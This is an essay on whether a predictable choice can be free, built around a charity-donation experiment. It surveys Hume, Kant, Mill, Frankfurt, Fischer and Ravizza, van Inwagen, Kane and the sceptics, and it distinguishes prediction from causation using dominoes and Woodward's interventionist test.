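# Whether a predictable choice can be free

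## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Free will is the kind of control over one's choices that seems to make it fair to praise or blame people for what they do. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether anyone has it, and mostly about whether it could exist in a world where earlier events determine later ones. A related but narrower question is whether a choice would still be free if someone could predict it.

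Suppose you have $1,000 to give to one of two charities, one that funds cancer research and one that feeds hungry people. You think for a few seconds, then press the left-hand key, for hunger relief. The example comes from an experiment that Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) report in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, in which volunteers made choices like this one while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) later used it in *Only what exists can cause* to ask how prediction affects freedom.

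Suppose someone predicts your choice before you make it. The predictor might be an old friend who knows that you have given to food banks for years. It might be a neuroscientist who has scanned your brain during many earlier choices and spots a pattern that has usually come before a press of the left key. Or it might be an engineer running a complete simulation of your brain, neuron by neuron, on a computer fast enough to finish before you decide. Most people have such a friend. Laboratory versions of the brain-scan prediction exist for very simple choices, but nobody has built the simulation.

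Each forecast was made before you decided, and each was right, so it can seem that you had nothing left to decide. Tononi and colleagues expect the simulation to produce an "eerie feeling of alienation", a sense of being a puppet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* similarly describes a demon who foresaw your whole life and now watches you live it as one watches a marionette. But the entry adds that the demon hardly matters, because people are alarmed by the thought of the strings, which would be there whether or not anyone could use them to predict the future.

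### Determined, predictable, caused, forced

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow exactly one future. If it is true, the state of the whole world in 1900, combined with the laws, entailed that you would press the left key. Determinism could be true even if nobody knew the past or the laws. As *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) points out, the planets followed the law of gravitation long before anyone knew it.

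An event is predictable if some predictor, with given information and computing power, can correctly say in advance that it will happen. Predictability therefore depends partly on knowledge, so your friend may be able to predict a donation that a stranger could not. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace conflated predictability with determinism when he described an intelligence that knew every force and position at one instant and could calculate the entire future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later mathematical work showed that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have enough computing power to do this.

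Even in a simple system where only one path is possible, nobody with finite instruments may be able to predict that path beyond a short horizon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes a frictionless billiard table with a rounded obstacle on it and a single ball moving by Newton's laws. The ball's starting position and direction fix its whole path. Two nearly identical shots stay close together after bouncing off a straight cushion, but they diverge after bouncing off the obstacle, because the ball meets its curved surface at a slightly different angle each time. Suppose every bounce off the obstacle multiplies the gap in direction by ten. An error of a billionth of a degree in measuring the shot grows to one degree after nine of these bounces, and the forecast is worthless a bounce or two later. Measuring the shot ten times more precisely extends the forecast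 by only one bounce.

How far ahead one predicts matters, because a choice takes seconds. It also matters how precisely and how often one records the ball's position. The record would look random if it showed only which quarter of the table the ball was in every 30 seconds, but not if it showed the ball's position to within two centimetres ten times a second.

Forecasts can succeed without determinism, too. On the common reading of quantum mechanics, nothing settles when a particular radium atom will decay, and the theory supplies only probabilities. Yet physicists predict half-lives, the time in which half of a sample decays, to many decimal places. They can do so because chance deviations nearly cancel in large numbers: out of 10^20 atoms, the number that decay within one half-life typically strays from half by about one part in ten billion. (Some rival readings of quantum mechanics are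 fully deterministic, and physics has not settled which reading is right.)

In the charity experiment, volunteers first rated 50 non-profit organisations from 1 to 7 by how much they would like to support each with $1,000. They then chose between pairs, knowing that a lottery could turn any of these choices into a real donation. The 18 people whose data Maoz and colleagues analysed picked the organisation they had rated higher 91% of the time, so anyone who had seen the ratings could have predicted the choices with that accuracy. The figure rose to 99% when the ratings were at least four points apart and fell to 83% when they were one point apart. In other rounds, both organisations stood to receive $500 whichever one the volunteer chose, and the choices matched the ratings only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Choices made for reasons, as in the first kind of round, are called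 deliberate, and choices between options that nothing favours are called arbitrary.

Predicting key presses correctly 99 times in 100 cannot show that determinism is true. A predictor could be that accurate whether the laws of nature fixed every key press or left each one a small chance of going the other way.

The worry would remain even if determinism were false. The entry on determinism describes a world where particles appear at random, but only once every thousand years in any very large region of space. Determinism is strictly false in that world, but the randomness would make no difference over the few seconds of your choice. Whether brains are like that is in dispute. Tononi and colleagues think quantum chance is unlikely to influence a decision on that timescale. Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, argue that physics supports neither strict determinism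 nor the popular fallback view that brains are deterministic for all practical purposes.

Causation is a third idea. One classical formulation of the free will problem, in another entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the premise that if an event is caused, then it is causally determined. The British philosopher G.E.M. Anscombe rejected this premise in *Causality and determination*. On her account, an effect derives from its cause, but the meaning of "cause" does not require that the effect had to follow. If a bomb is wired to a Geiger counter and a weak radioactive source beside the counter sets it off, the source caused the explosion, even though it might never have triggered the counter. In the same way, your concern about hunger could cause your donation without making it inevitable.

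Being forced to do something is different from being caused to do it. Somebody who grabs your finger and pushes it onto the key has forced the outcome. Force can also be internal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives the example of Luke, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he cannot even choose to go outside. People rely heavily on this distinction in ordinary practice. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, notes that judges treat a premeditated crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker, without asking whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature. Thirst and a liking for beer may cause a man to walk to the fridge, but most people would call those his reasons for going. Incompatibilists, discussed below, think determinism would take away his freedom even if nothing forced him.

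"There was nothing left to decide" often sounds like fatalism, which determinism does not imply. If your donation were fated, it would reach the hunger charity whatever you did. Determinism allows that the money would have gone to cancer research if you had pressed the other key.

### Two levels of prediction

The three predictions are based on different information. Your friend makes a high-level prediction, reasoning from your values and beliefs to what you will do. The simulation produces a micro-physical prediction by calculating the successive states of neurons, or of smaller parts, and the idea of hunger need not appear in the calculation. The prediction from the scanner fits neither type neatly. The neuroscientist looks at brain activity but, instead of calculating how it will unfold, relies on a pattern that has accompanied left-hand presses in the past.

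Tononi and colleagues expect high-level forecasts to stay partial and coarse, but they think a simulation could one day be nearly perfect over a few seconds in a controlled setting. They call such a simulation a shortcut because it can give the next state without an account of what caused it. The simulation makes people feel like puppets, while a friend's correct guess seldom does. Whether this difference in feeling comes with any difference in freedom is a separate question.

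### The positions, and two meanings of "free"

Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Many of them judge whether a choice is free by how it came about, for instance by whether the process behind it would have responded to different reasons. Incompatibilists hold that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to the political movement, are incompatibilists who believe that people have free will and therefore that determinism is false.

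Sceptics hold that nobody has free will. Some argue from determinism, while others think indeterminism would not give us free will either. Galen Strawson argues that you act as you do because of the way you are, so to be truly responsible for an act you would have to have chosen the way you are, for reasons you had also chosen, and so on without end. List cites a survey of professional philosophers in which almost 60% described themselves as compatibilists.

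Part of the disagreement is about what the words mean. When people say a choice was up to them, they may mean that they could have chosen otherwise, or that they were the source of the choice. Many philosophers think free will involves both.

Suppose you gave to hunger relief. On an old compatibilist account of the ability to do otherwise, you could have given to cancer research if you would have done so had you chosen to. Determinism doesn't rule out this ability, because the test concerns what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. But Luke's case is a problem for the account. He would go outside if he chose to, so he passes the test, yet he plainly lacks the ability to go outside because he cannot make that choice.

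A stricter test is whether another choice was still possible with everything held fixed up to the moment of decision. Under determinism, it never is. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen built the best-known case for incompatibilism along these lines. If determinism is true, he argued, your acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past. Neither of those is up to you, so your acts aren't either. Compatibilists reply that the strict test demands more than freedom needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free will reports that compatibilists still seem to lack a test that excludes Luke but includes an ordinary person whose choices happen to be determined.

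Sourcehood is about the actual history of the choice. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published thought experiments designed to separate it from the ability to do otherwise, and a similar one works with the charities. A neurosurgeon has secretly put a device in your brain. If you show any inclination towards cancer research, the device will make you choose hunger relief. You show none and choose hunger relief on your own, so the device never acts. It seems that you could not have chosen otherwise and that the choice was still yours.

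Critics reply that if the absence of that early inclination guarantees what you will choose, the story assumes determinism and will not persuade an incompatibilist. If it does not guarantee your choice, you could still have switched.

Philosophers split the same way over Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers that he could do no other. Daniel Dennett accepted this and still counted the act as free, because Luther was its author. List thinks Luther could have recanted, though only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

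### Why chance does not help

Randomness can make a choice harder to predict without necessarily making it freer. Suppose an undetermined quantum event in your brain tips you towards giving to hunger relief. If we reran the world many times from the instant before that event, you would sometimes give to hunger relief and sometimes to cancer research, even though your values and all your earlier thoughts were the same in each run. The engineer with the simulation could no longer be sure which you would choose.

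More than one outcome is now possible, but the ability to do otherwise requires more than that. A roulette ball can land on red or black, but it has no ability to choose between them. The quantum event also doesn't make you any more the source of the choice, since it is the only thing that differs between the runs. Tononi and colleagues, who believe in free will, say that the action in such a case would be due to chance, not will.

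Libertarians know this objection well, and they do not claim that chance alone makes a choice free. Some say that a free choice is one that your own reasons cause without making it inevitable. Others say that you yourself cause it, beyond anything your reasons do, which many critics find obscure. Libertarians often answer the charge that nobody controls an undetermined choice by saying that you exercise control in the act of choosing, not beforehand. Potter and colleagues reach much the same problem from physics. They argue that if the present state of the world leaves many futures open, then there are plenty of alternatives, and what needs explaining is how a person brings about the one she wants.

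## A friend who knows what you will choose

Your old friend can predict your donation without equipment because she knows that you went hungry as a student, that you have given to food banks for years, and that you would be ashamed to stop now. Four classic texts on free will discuss predictions like hers. In all four, the person whose choice is predicted stays as free, or as responsible, as before, but the writers disagree about why.

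### Hume, Kant, Mill and Bradley

In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a chapter of his first *Enquiry* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines a prisoner with no money or influence. The gaoler's stubbornness, as much as the walls and bars, convinces the prisoner that he cannot escape. If he tries anyway, he works on the stone and iron, because he thinks they are more likely to give way than the gaoler. On the way to the scaffold, he foresees his death as surely from the loyalty of his guards as from the axe.

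In Hume's story, a prisoner predicts what his guards will do, and the guards are free by Hume's definition. He defines liberty as "a power of acting or not acting" as one's will determines, and says everyone has it except a prisoner in chains. A guard could let the prisoner go if he chose to, but the prisoner knows that he won't. Hume is just as sure that a rich and honest friend will not stab him for his silver inkstand. He admits that the friend might suddenly go mad, but compares this to the possibility that an earthquake might bring the house down.

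Hume uses "necessity" to mean only that similar actions regularly follow similar motives, and that an observer can therefore infer one from the other. He thinks physical causes involve nothing more either. So he comes close to treating determinism and predictability as the same thing. Hume says that an observer who fails to predict someone's action still assumes he could have predicted it if he had known every detail of the person's situation and temper.

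Kant claims in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that if we knew all of a man's motives, even the smallest, and every outside event that could influence them, we could calculate his future conduct "with as great certainty as a lunar or solar eclipse" (Thomas Abbott's translation). Kant adds that we could still maintain that the man is free.

A few pages before this sentence, which sounds like Hume when read alone, Kant rejects Hume's kind of answer as a "wretched subterfuge". That answer, as Kant describes it, calls an action free because its causes lie inside the person, in his own ideas and desires. Kant replies that a clockwork turnspit also moves by itself once someone has wound it up. An action that happens in time follows from what happened earlier, he argues, and "time past is no longer in my power". He therefore places freedom outside time. In his view, the person we observe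 is part of nature and as predictable as the moon, but the same person as he is in himself does not exist in time, and his whole observable character is his own doing. Kant concedes that this is very hard to explain clearly, and few compatibilists have followed him.

Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), returns to Hume's view. He writes that we don't feel any less free when close friends are sure what we will do, and that we sometimes resent it when they are unsure. You might be offended, for example, if a friend said, "I wasn't certain you'd return the wallet." Mill adds that religious defenders of free will had always held it to be consistent with God's foreknowledge, and he argues that it must then be consistent with anyone else's.

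Mill blames the word "necessity" for making people find determinism oppressive. People use it for causes that nothing can counteract, such as a total lack of air. Death by poison is also caused, but an antidote can sometimes prevent it. Mill argues that human motives are like the poison because another motive can always counteract them, except in some cases of mania.

In an 1876 essay, the English philosopher F. H. Bradley asked which predictions ordinary people mind. (A law journal reprinted much of the essay in *Anglo-American Philosophies of Penal Law* (1911).) Bradley thought the ordinary man is content for others to predict that he will not rob his employer, and would even be insulted by the suggestion that he might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Herbert Bradley's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that this puts him at odds with philosophers who say that a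 free person could choose any act at any time.

Now suppose that at forty the same man sees a calculation, made before his birth, of every event in his life, "rationally deduced" from his natural endowment and his circumstances. Bradley expects him to be "most seriously perplexed, and in a manner outraged", but does not say that the man would doubt his own responsibility. A friend's prediction takes the man's character as given, while this calculation derives his character from things that are not him. Bradley thought such a calculation impossible.

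He also gives a more ordinary example, in which someone repeatedly predicts which fruit a man will pick from a large selection, a different one each time. The man is satisfied if the predictor says "I've noticed your habits", but if no habit explains the successes, he feels that the predictor knows something they have no right to know.

Bradley's distinction does not quite match the one between high-level and micro-physical prediction. His calculator starts before the man exists. An engineer who simulates your brain starts from the brain you have now, with your character already formed, but calculates without referring to that character. The simulation therefore resembles each of Bradley's two cases in one respect, so his report of which predictions people mind does not settle how they should regard this one.

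### The argument from reasons

Hume and Mill supply most of what a modern compatibilist needs. Applied to the donation, the argument runs as follows.

1. Your reasons cause your decision. You care about hungry people, and you believe that this charity feeds them.
2. Your decision causes your finger to press the left key.
3. So someone who knows your reasons, and how much each weighs with you, can predict the key press.
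4. Her forecast does not alter your reasons, your decision or the connection between them.
5. A choice is free if it comes from a person's own reasons in this way and nothing compels it.
6. So your choice can be both predictable and free.

Premise 3 requires only that a prediction will probably be right. The volunteers' ratings of the charities were enough to predict most of their deliberate choices, and a friend who knew more about them might do better. The premise does not apply to arbitrary choices. Someone who could predict those would have to be using something other than this kind of knowledge, which may be why Bradley's man dislikes the prediction about the fruit.

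Premise 4 assumes that your friend keeps the forecast to herself, since hearing it could give you a new reason. Her forecast doesn't become a threat to your freedom as it gets more accurate. Suppose she learns more about you each year and her accuracy climbs from 90% to 99.9%. You still weigh the same considerations on the day, and you would still have chosen differently if the charity had turned out to be a fraud.

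Many incompatibilists can accept the first four premises but dispute the fifth, because reasons you could not help having may not be enough for freedom. The fifth premise is also difficult for compatibilists, who must explain what counts as compulsion. A compulsion can be as much a part of someone as her love of cooking, and it can make her just as predictable.

### Fischer and Ravizza on responding to reasons

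The American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer an explanation in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) based on the process that actually produced the act, which they call its mechanism. Ordinary deliberation is one mechanism and an overwhelming urge is another. Todd and Tognazzini's *A Problem for Guidance Control* (2008) gives the theory's definition of guidance control, the control that moral responsibility requires. A person has guidance control of an act if it comes from the person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.

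Receptivity, one of the two parts of responding to reasons, is the capacity to recognise them. Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50. We ask whether, with the same kind of mechanism at work, you would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy. One such case is not enough, because if you saw $5 million as too much but $6 million as fine, nobody could make sense of how you treat prices. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require regular receptivity, which means that the cases in which you would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise form an understandable pattern. You must also be able to recognise some moral reasons.

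Reactivity is the capacity to turn a recognised reason into a choice and then an act. The requirement for reactivity is much weaker. It is met if there is at least one possible situation in which the same kind of mechanism operates, you recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and you do otherwise for that reason.

A mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive if it has regular receptivity and weak reactivity. Fischer and Ravizza present this as a position between two that fail. Strong responsiveness requires that you would always follow a sufficient reason if there were one. That is too strict, because a student who knows she should revise and goes to a party anyway fails the test, yet we hold her responsible for going. Weak responsiveness requires only a single case of recognising and following a reason. Even a man who attacks strangers and would stop only if one of them wore a green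 hat would meet that condition, so it is too weak.

The mechanism must also be the person's own. On this theory, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. A child learns that her choices have effects and sees herself as the source of those effects. She also accepts that others may fairly resent or thank her for them, and she bases these beliefs on evidence. Fischer, in *The Free Will Revolution*, says that someone who has done this has made certain mechanisms "his own". *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) describes the same condition as an attitude towards a kind of process, in which people see themselves as the agents of whatever behaviour it produces. Because the attitude covers the kind of process, you do not have to adopt it again for every donation.

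### A donor and a compulsive hand-washer

A man gives to a hunger charity every December, and a woman scrubs her hands for twenty minutes every evening. His friend predicts what he will do and her husband predicts what she will do, and each is right 99 times in 100. Below are ten ways their circumstances could change. The cases and outcomes are invented to show what one would have to compare.

| Change for the donor | His gift | Change for the hand-washer | Her evening |
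|---|---|---|---|
| The charity's treasurer has stolen past gifts | Switches | Her hands are bleeding | Washes |
| The charity has more food than it can distribute | Switches | She has just had a long shower | Washes |
| A sponsor will add $10,000 to any gift for cancer research | Switches | Her brother offers her $10,000 to skip one evening | Washes |
| His sister has cancer and asks for his help | Switches | Her daughter needs a lift to an exam | Washes |
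| A cancer trial will close without $1,000 by midnight | Switches | The last train leaves in five minutes | Washes |
| He remembers promising this year's gift to cancer research | Switches | She has promised her doctor to stop tonight | Washes |
| The gift would break his employer's rules and cost him his job | Switches | Being late again will cost her her job | Washes |
| Thieves have taken over the charity's payment page | Switches | The house is on fire | Runs outside |
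| The cancer charity sends a nicer calendar | Stays | The soap smells slightly odd | Washes |
| The left-hand key is a little stiff | Stays | The bathroom is a little cold | Washes |

The donor changes course eight times out of ten, and the hand-washer does so once. The last two rows contain no good reason to change, so the donor is right to ignore them. He follows all eight good reasons, while she follows one.

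Even with her hands under the tap, she would agree that she ought to be driving her daughter to the exam. She is still receptive to reasons, in that she recognizes them, but she has almost lost her reactivity, the ability to act on them. Predictability does not distinguish her from the donor, because a friend who knew him well could have filled in his column in advance.

The table also shows a weakness in the theory. Fischer and Ravizza require only one situation in which the person reacts, and the fire seems to provide it, so the hand-washer would have guidance control of her washing. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) discusses a similar objection by the philosopher Alfred Mele, who argued that weak reactivity is not enough.

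Fischer and Ravizza have two replies. First, they argue that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to all of them, so someone who fails to react usually had the capacity and did not use it. This is plausible for the student at the party but hard to believe of the hand-washer. Second, they argue that a fire triggers a different mechanism. Panic drives the hand-washer out of the house, while the process that operates on ordinary evenings does not react to any reason. This reply gives the right verdict, but it needs a way to distinguish mechanisms that does not depend on the verdict we want. According to Todd and Tognazzini, Fischer later argued that the theory could do without the claim that reactivity is all or nothing.

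Todd and Tognazzini find a similar gap in receptivity. Tony slaps you to amuse his friends. He can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he cannot see this about yours. If the pattern in which reasons he recognises is understandable, the theory implies that he is responsible for slapping you, although he could not have grasped the reason against it. If it is not, the theory implies that he is not responsible even for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason.

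They consider three repairs. The first is that someone who can recognise one reason can recognise every reason, which rules out blind spots that people plainly could have. The second limits this to reasons of the same type, but one can imagine a Tony who is blind to all pain. The third requires that the person be able to recognise the reason that was actually present. For the donor, that means asking whether he could have seen what was wrong with this charity this December, as well as whether he is generally sensible about charities.

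These problems concern where to draw the line between free and unfree choices. They don't make predictability the test of freedom, since the hand-washer, Tony and the donor could all be equally easy to predict.

### An intervener who is a good judge of people

Fischer and Ravizza assess the mechanism rather than everything the person could have done because of Frankfurt's thought experiments. In Frankfurt's version, a man called Black takes the place of the device in your brain that never had to act. Black will make Jones decide to do what Black wants, but only if it becomes clear that Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wanted.

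Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. He suggested replacing it with a narrower one that excuses people who acted *only because* they could not have done otherwise. Jones did not act for that reason. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, Jones's deliberation would respond to different reasons if Black did not interfere with it.

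Black is a predictor much like your friend. Frankfurt calls him "an excellent judge of such things", and his plan depends on reading some sign of what Jones will decide, perhaps a blush. The philosophers David Widerker, Carl Ginet and Robert Kane argued that relying on this sign assumes determinism. The example is open to this objection if the blush guarantees Jones's decision, but if it doesn't, Black could be too late to step in.

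Fischer answers that the story need not defeat incompatibilism on its own. It tests only whether lacking alternatives is enough by itself to remove responsibility, and Black's presence in the background seems to make no difference to whether the agent is responsible. Separate arguments are needed to settle whether determinism threatens responsibility in some other way.

In another reply, the device in your brain responds to a different sign. Suppose that you cannot choose cancer research without first thinking seriously about it. Whether you do so is up to you, and it would not settle your choice, since you might still prefer hunger relief. The device now acts only if you begin to think seriously about cancer research, and you never do. Nothing determined your choice, and the device did not have to forecast it, yet you could not have chosen cancer research. Critics point out that you could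 still have begun to think about it, which is an alternative of a kind. Defenders answer that this alternative is too slight to explain why you deserve credit for the gift, because it would only have led to a forced donation to the same charity.

The revised case avoids the original objection, but it works only for choices with a necessary first step of this sort. The objection also shows only that a perfectly reliable sign, available before the decision, may require determinism. A friend could be right 99 times in 100 even if determinism were false.

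### Van Inwagen's consequence argument

A version of van Inwagen's argument from *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) fits in a few lines. Let P be the statement that you press the left key. Let H describe the complete state of the world at some moment before people existed, and let L state the laws of nature. "N" before a statement means that it is true and nobody has or ever had any choice about it.

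The argument uses two rules. Rule A is that nobody has a choice about anything that is necessarily true. Rule B is that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about the fact that if p then q, then nobody has a choice about q.

1. Necessarily, if H and L are both true, then P is true. (This is determinism.)
2. So, necessarily, if H, then if L then P. (This restates line 1.)
3. N(if H, then if L then P). (Rule A.)
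4. N(H). (Nobody has a choice about the remote past.)
5. N(if L then P). (Rule B, from 3 and 4.)
6. N(L). (Nobody has a choice about the laws.)
7. N(P). (Rule B, from 5 and 6.)

Kant's remark that past time is no longer in my power is close to line 4. Van Inwagen adds a precise account of how powerlessness would pass from the past to the present.

One objection shows that the rules fail as first stated. A fair coin that nobody tosses doesn't land heads, and nobody has a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same goes for tails. The two rules together then imply that nobody has a choice about the coin landing neither heads nor tails. But you do have a choice about that, since you could toss it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and repaired the argument by strengthening the meaning of "no choice".

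Suppose that determinism is true and that you could have pressed the right-hand key. Had you pressed it, either the remote past or the laws would have been slightly different. David Lewis argues that this gives you no incredible power. He grants that you could have done something such that, if you had done it, some actual law would not have held, but he denies that you could have caused a law to fail, as you would by throwing a stone faster than light. Incompatibilists respond that an ability you could use only if the laws had been different is of little use when you choose. Compatibilists who share Hume's view of causes reject the premise about laws more directly. If laws only summarise everything that ever happens, your key press is among the facts they summarise, so it is less obvious that you have no influence over the laws.

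Fischer takes a third position. He is willing to grant that nobody could have done otherwise if determinism is true, but he holds that people can still be responsible, because guidance control does not require alternatives. He therefore needs something like Frankfurt's story to be right.

None of this settles whether determinism leaves us free. But no line of the argument is about a predictor, so the argument would be just as strong if your friend didn't exist. If determinism is false, line 1 fails, even if she still predicts your donations with very few mistakes.

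### Kane's undetermined choices

Robert Kane, an American libertarian, accepted that a choice could be free even if your character made it certain. Martin Luther, for example, may really have been unable to recant. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), Kane says that such an act is free only if the person is partly responsible, through earlier choices, for having become someone who would act that way. To avoid an endless regress, some of those earlier choices must have been undetermined, and Kane calls these self-forming actions. One of yours might have been at twenty-two, when you were torn between spending your first bonus on a holiday and giving it to the food bank. A friend could have given odds on your choice but could not have been certain of it. If enough choices like that made you generous, your gift today is free even though your friend can predict it.

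Kane's best-known example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting. Kane suggests that this conflict stirs up activity in her brain that is sensitive to tiny undetermined events, so either effort may succeed. Whichever she ends up doing, she was trying to do it and had her own reasons.

Compatibilists give the same reply they give to libertarians generally, that chance gives her no extra control. Cyr's *Taking Hobart Seriously* discusses an early version of this reply. In 1934 the philosopher Dickinson Miller, writing as R. E. Hobart, said that any absence of determination in a choice is "no gain to freedom, but sheer loss". Cyr argues that Hobart required only a deterministic link between an act and its immediate causes, so particles elsewhere could swerve at random. Many readers had taken Hobart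 to mean that free will needs a wholly deterministic world.

Cyr thinks even that is too strict. If your reasons made it overwhelmingly likely, but not certain, that you would give to hunger relief, it would be odd to say you did not give freely. He thinks the point about control still holds, and it fits Kane well. The businesswoman may act for her own reasons whichever effort wins, but she would also do so if those reasons had settled the matter, and then the outcome would depend more on her.

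Kane answers with the example of a man who slams his fist down on a glass table to break it, when chance events in his arm leave it undetermined whether he will succeed. If the glass breaks, he broke it, and he cannot excuse himself by pointing to chance. That seems right, but he was trying to do only one thing, while the businesswoman is trying to do two incompatible things and chance determines which attempt succeeds.

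Kane's view also depends on facts about the brain that nobody has established. It requires undetermined events that happen at the right moments in people's lives and have enough influence to tip a difficult decision. Fischer thinks it is an advantage of his own view that whether we are free agents would not depend on what physicists discover. An incompatibilist can fairly reply that Fischer's view could be convenient in this way and still be false.

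### The sceptics

Kane allows that some people are free, but Derk Pereboom thinks that nobody is, in the sense that would make us deserve blame or praise simply for what we have done. He argues that we don't deserve blame for acts determined by factors beyond our control, and that chance would give us no more control. He supports the first claim with cases of people manipulated by others. Pereboom reports in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer answers the most direct of these cases by saying that the mechanism that produced the act was not the person's own. Pereboom would keep some practices of holding people to account. He thinks we could still restrain dangerous people and ask wrongdoers to change, since those aims concern the future.

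Hume anticipated the reasoning behind this scepticism. He imagined a critic arguing that if causes form an unbroken chain, then whoever started it, namely God, is to blame for everything, just as a man who sets off a mine is responsible for the explosion however long the fuse. Hume replied that feelings of approval and blame arise naturally when we consider a person's character, and that no remote theory can dislodge them. A man robbed of a large sum is not comforted by hearing that it was all for the best. Hume's reply explains why people will go on blaming each other, but it does not show that they are right to do so, which is what Pereboom disputes.

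In *Free Will* (2012), Sam Harris starts from experience. He had coffee one morning instead of tea, and says he is in no position to know why. In his view, the thought came to him, as all thoughts do, from causes he was not aware of and did not choose. He compares compatibilism to telling a puppet that it is free as long as it loves its strings. Part of the reply is that the choice between coffee and tea is nearly arbitrary, so one would expect reasons to run out. But you can say why you gave to hunger relief, and evidence of fraud would have changed your mind. A puppet cannot respond to reasons in this way, even if it loves its strings. Harris could answer that you did not choose which reasons would move you. That is true, but this objection is about where your reasons came from and no longer depends on how thoughts arise in your mind.

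Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist, makes that complaint in *Determined* (2023). He traces an act back through the neurons active a second earlier, that morning's hormones, adolescence, childhood, the womb, genes and the culture of one's ancestors. He challenges anyone who believes in free will to point to a neuron that fired independently of all this. Compatibilists don't need one, because they never claimed that free choices lack a history, and a neuron that fired without an earlier cause would be no use to you. The donor and the hand-washer both have complete histories like the one Sapolsky traces, but the donor's history made him able to act on the reasons he sees, while the hand-washer's left him mostly unable to.

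Mill had met an earlier version of the argument among the followers of Robert Owen, the social reformer, who taught that a man's character "is formed for him, and not by him". Mill answered that it is formed both for him and by him. Our wish to be different is one of the causes that shape us, and we can act on it as our parents and teachers did, by changing our circumstances. A man who wants to drink less can stop walking home past the pub. The Owenite replies that circumstances also gave him the wish. "Most true", Mill concedes, and he accepts that the Owenite can't be refuted on this point. But he distinguishes having no power to change from having a power we use only if we want to.

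Given this concession, the two sides disagree about what deserving blame requires. If it requires having made yourself from the beginning, the sceptics are right, even about creatures whom nobody could predict. If it requires being able to see reasons and act on them, many people meet the requirement, including most of those whose friends know exactly what they will do.

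## Two rows of falling dominoes: predicting an event and causing it

Two rows of dominoes stand side by side on a table, with a wooden bar in front of them. When the bar tips over, it knocks down the first domino in each row, and both rows fall at the same pace. Someone who watches only the left row can predict when each domino in the right row will fall. But if you removed the left row beforehand, the right row would fall just the same.

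Tononi and colleagues use two rows like these to distinguish prediction from causation. Each domino's fall predicts the next fall in both rows but causes only the next fall in its own row. They credit the argument to *Causal reductionism and causal structures* (2021), a paper by Grasso, Albantakis, Lang and colleagues on what can count as a cause in a brain.

### Seeing a domino fall and pushing it over

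To make the difference exact, suppose the bar tips over in half of all trials. When it does, each row has a one-in-ten chance of stalling among its first four dominoes, independently of the other row. Neither row ever stalls after its fourth domino. L5 and L6 are the fifth and sixth dominoes on the left, and R6 is the sixth on the right.

In 1,000 trials the bar tips about 500 times. L5 falls in 450 of those trials, R6 falls in 450, and both fall in 405. So if you see L5 fall, the chance that R6 will fall is 405 out of 450, or 90%. If you hadn't looked, you would have put it at 450 out of 1,000, or 45%.

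If you run 1,000 more trials and push L5 over by hand each time, whether or not the bar tips, L6 falls in all of them. R6 falls in 450, as it would have if you had left L5 alone.

| What happens to L5 | L6 falls | R6 falls |
|---|---|---|
| You see it fall | 100% | 90% |
| You see it stay up | 0% | 8% |
| You push it over | 100% | 45% |
| You hold it up | 0% | 45% |

If L5 falls without your help, the bar must have tipped, and R6 falls in 90% of the trials in which the bar tips. If you push L5 yourself, its fall is no evidence about the bar. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(R6 | L5) is the probability that R6 falls given that you see L5 fall, which here is 0.9. P(R6 | do(L5)) is the probability that R6 falls given that you make L5 fall, which is 0.45.

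Your old friend's forecast is like the left-hand row of dominoes, and your donation is like the right-hand row. Your years of giving to food banks led to both, and changing a forecast that she keeps to herself would not change your gift. This result is limited, though. The right-hand dominoes still fall because the bar tipped, and someone who thinks determinism takes away our freedom is worried about earlier causes like the bar.

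### Woodward's test

The philosopher James Woodward generalized the push into a test of causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if, in some circumstances, intervening to change X would also change Y or the probability of Y. *Can Physics Make Us Free?* (2017) gives the simplest case, with two variables, C and E, each either 0 or 1. C causes E if setting C to 1 makes E equal 1 and setting C to 0 makes E equal 0.

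Your push is an intervention in Woodward's sense only if it changes L5 and overrides whatever else would have decided whether L5 fell. It must affect R6 only through L5, so you can't jolt the table. It also must not be correlated with the other causes of R6, so you can't push L5 only when you have seen the bar tip. Medical researchers meet similar requirements when they assign a drug at random instead of comparing patients who chose to take it with patients who didn't.

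Woodward accepts that this account explains causation in terms that are already causal, such as "change" and "route". He wanted to say what a causal claim commits you to, and did not think causation could be defined in non-causal terms. The account also doesn't require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention. The moon counts as a cause of the tides because moving it would change them, even though nobody can move it.

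### The flagpole and the barometer

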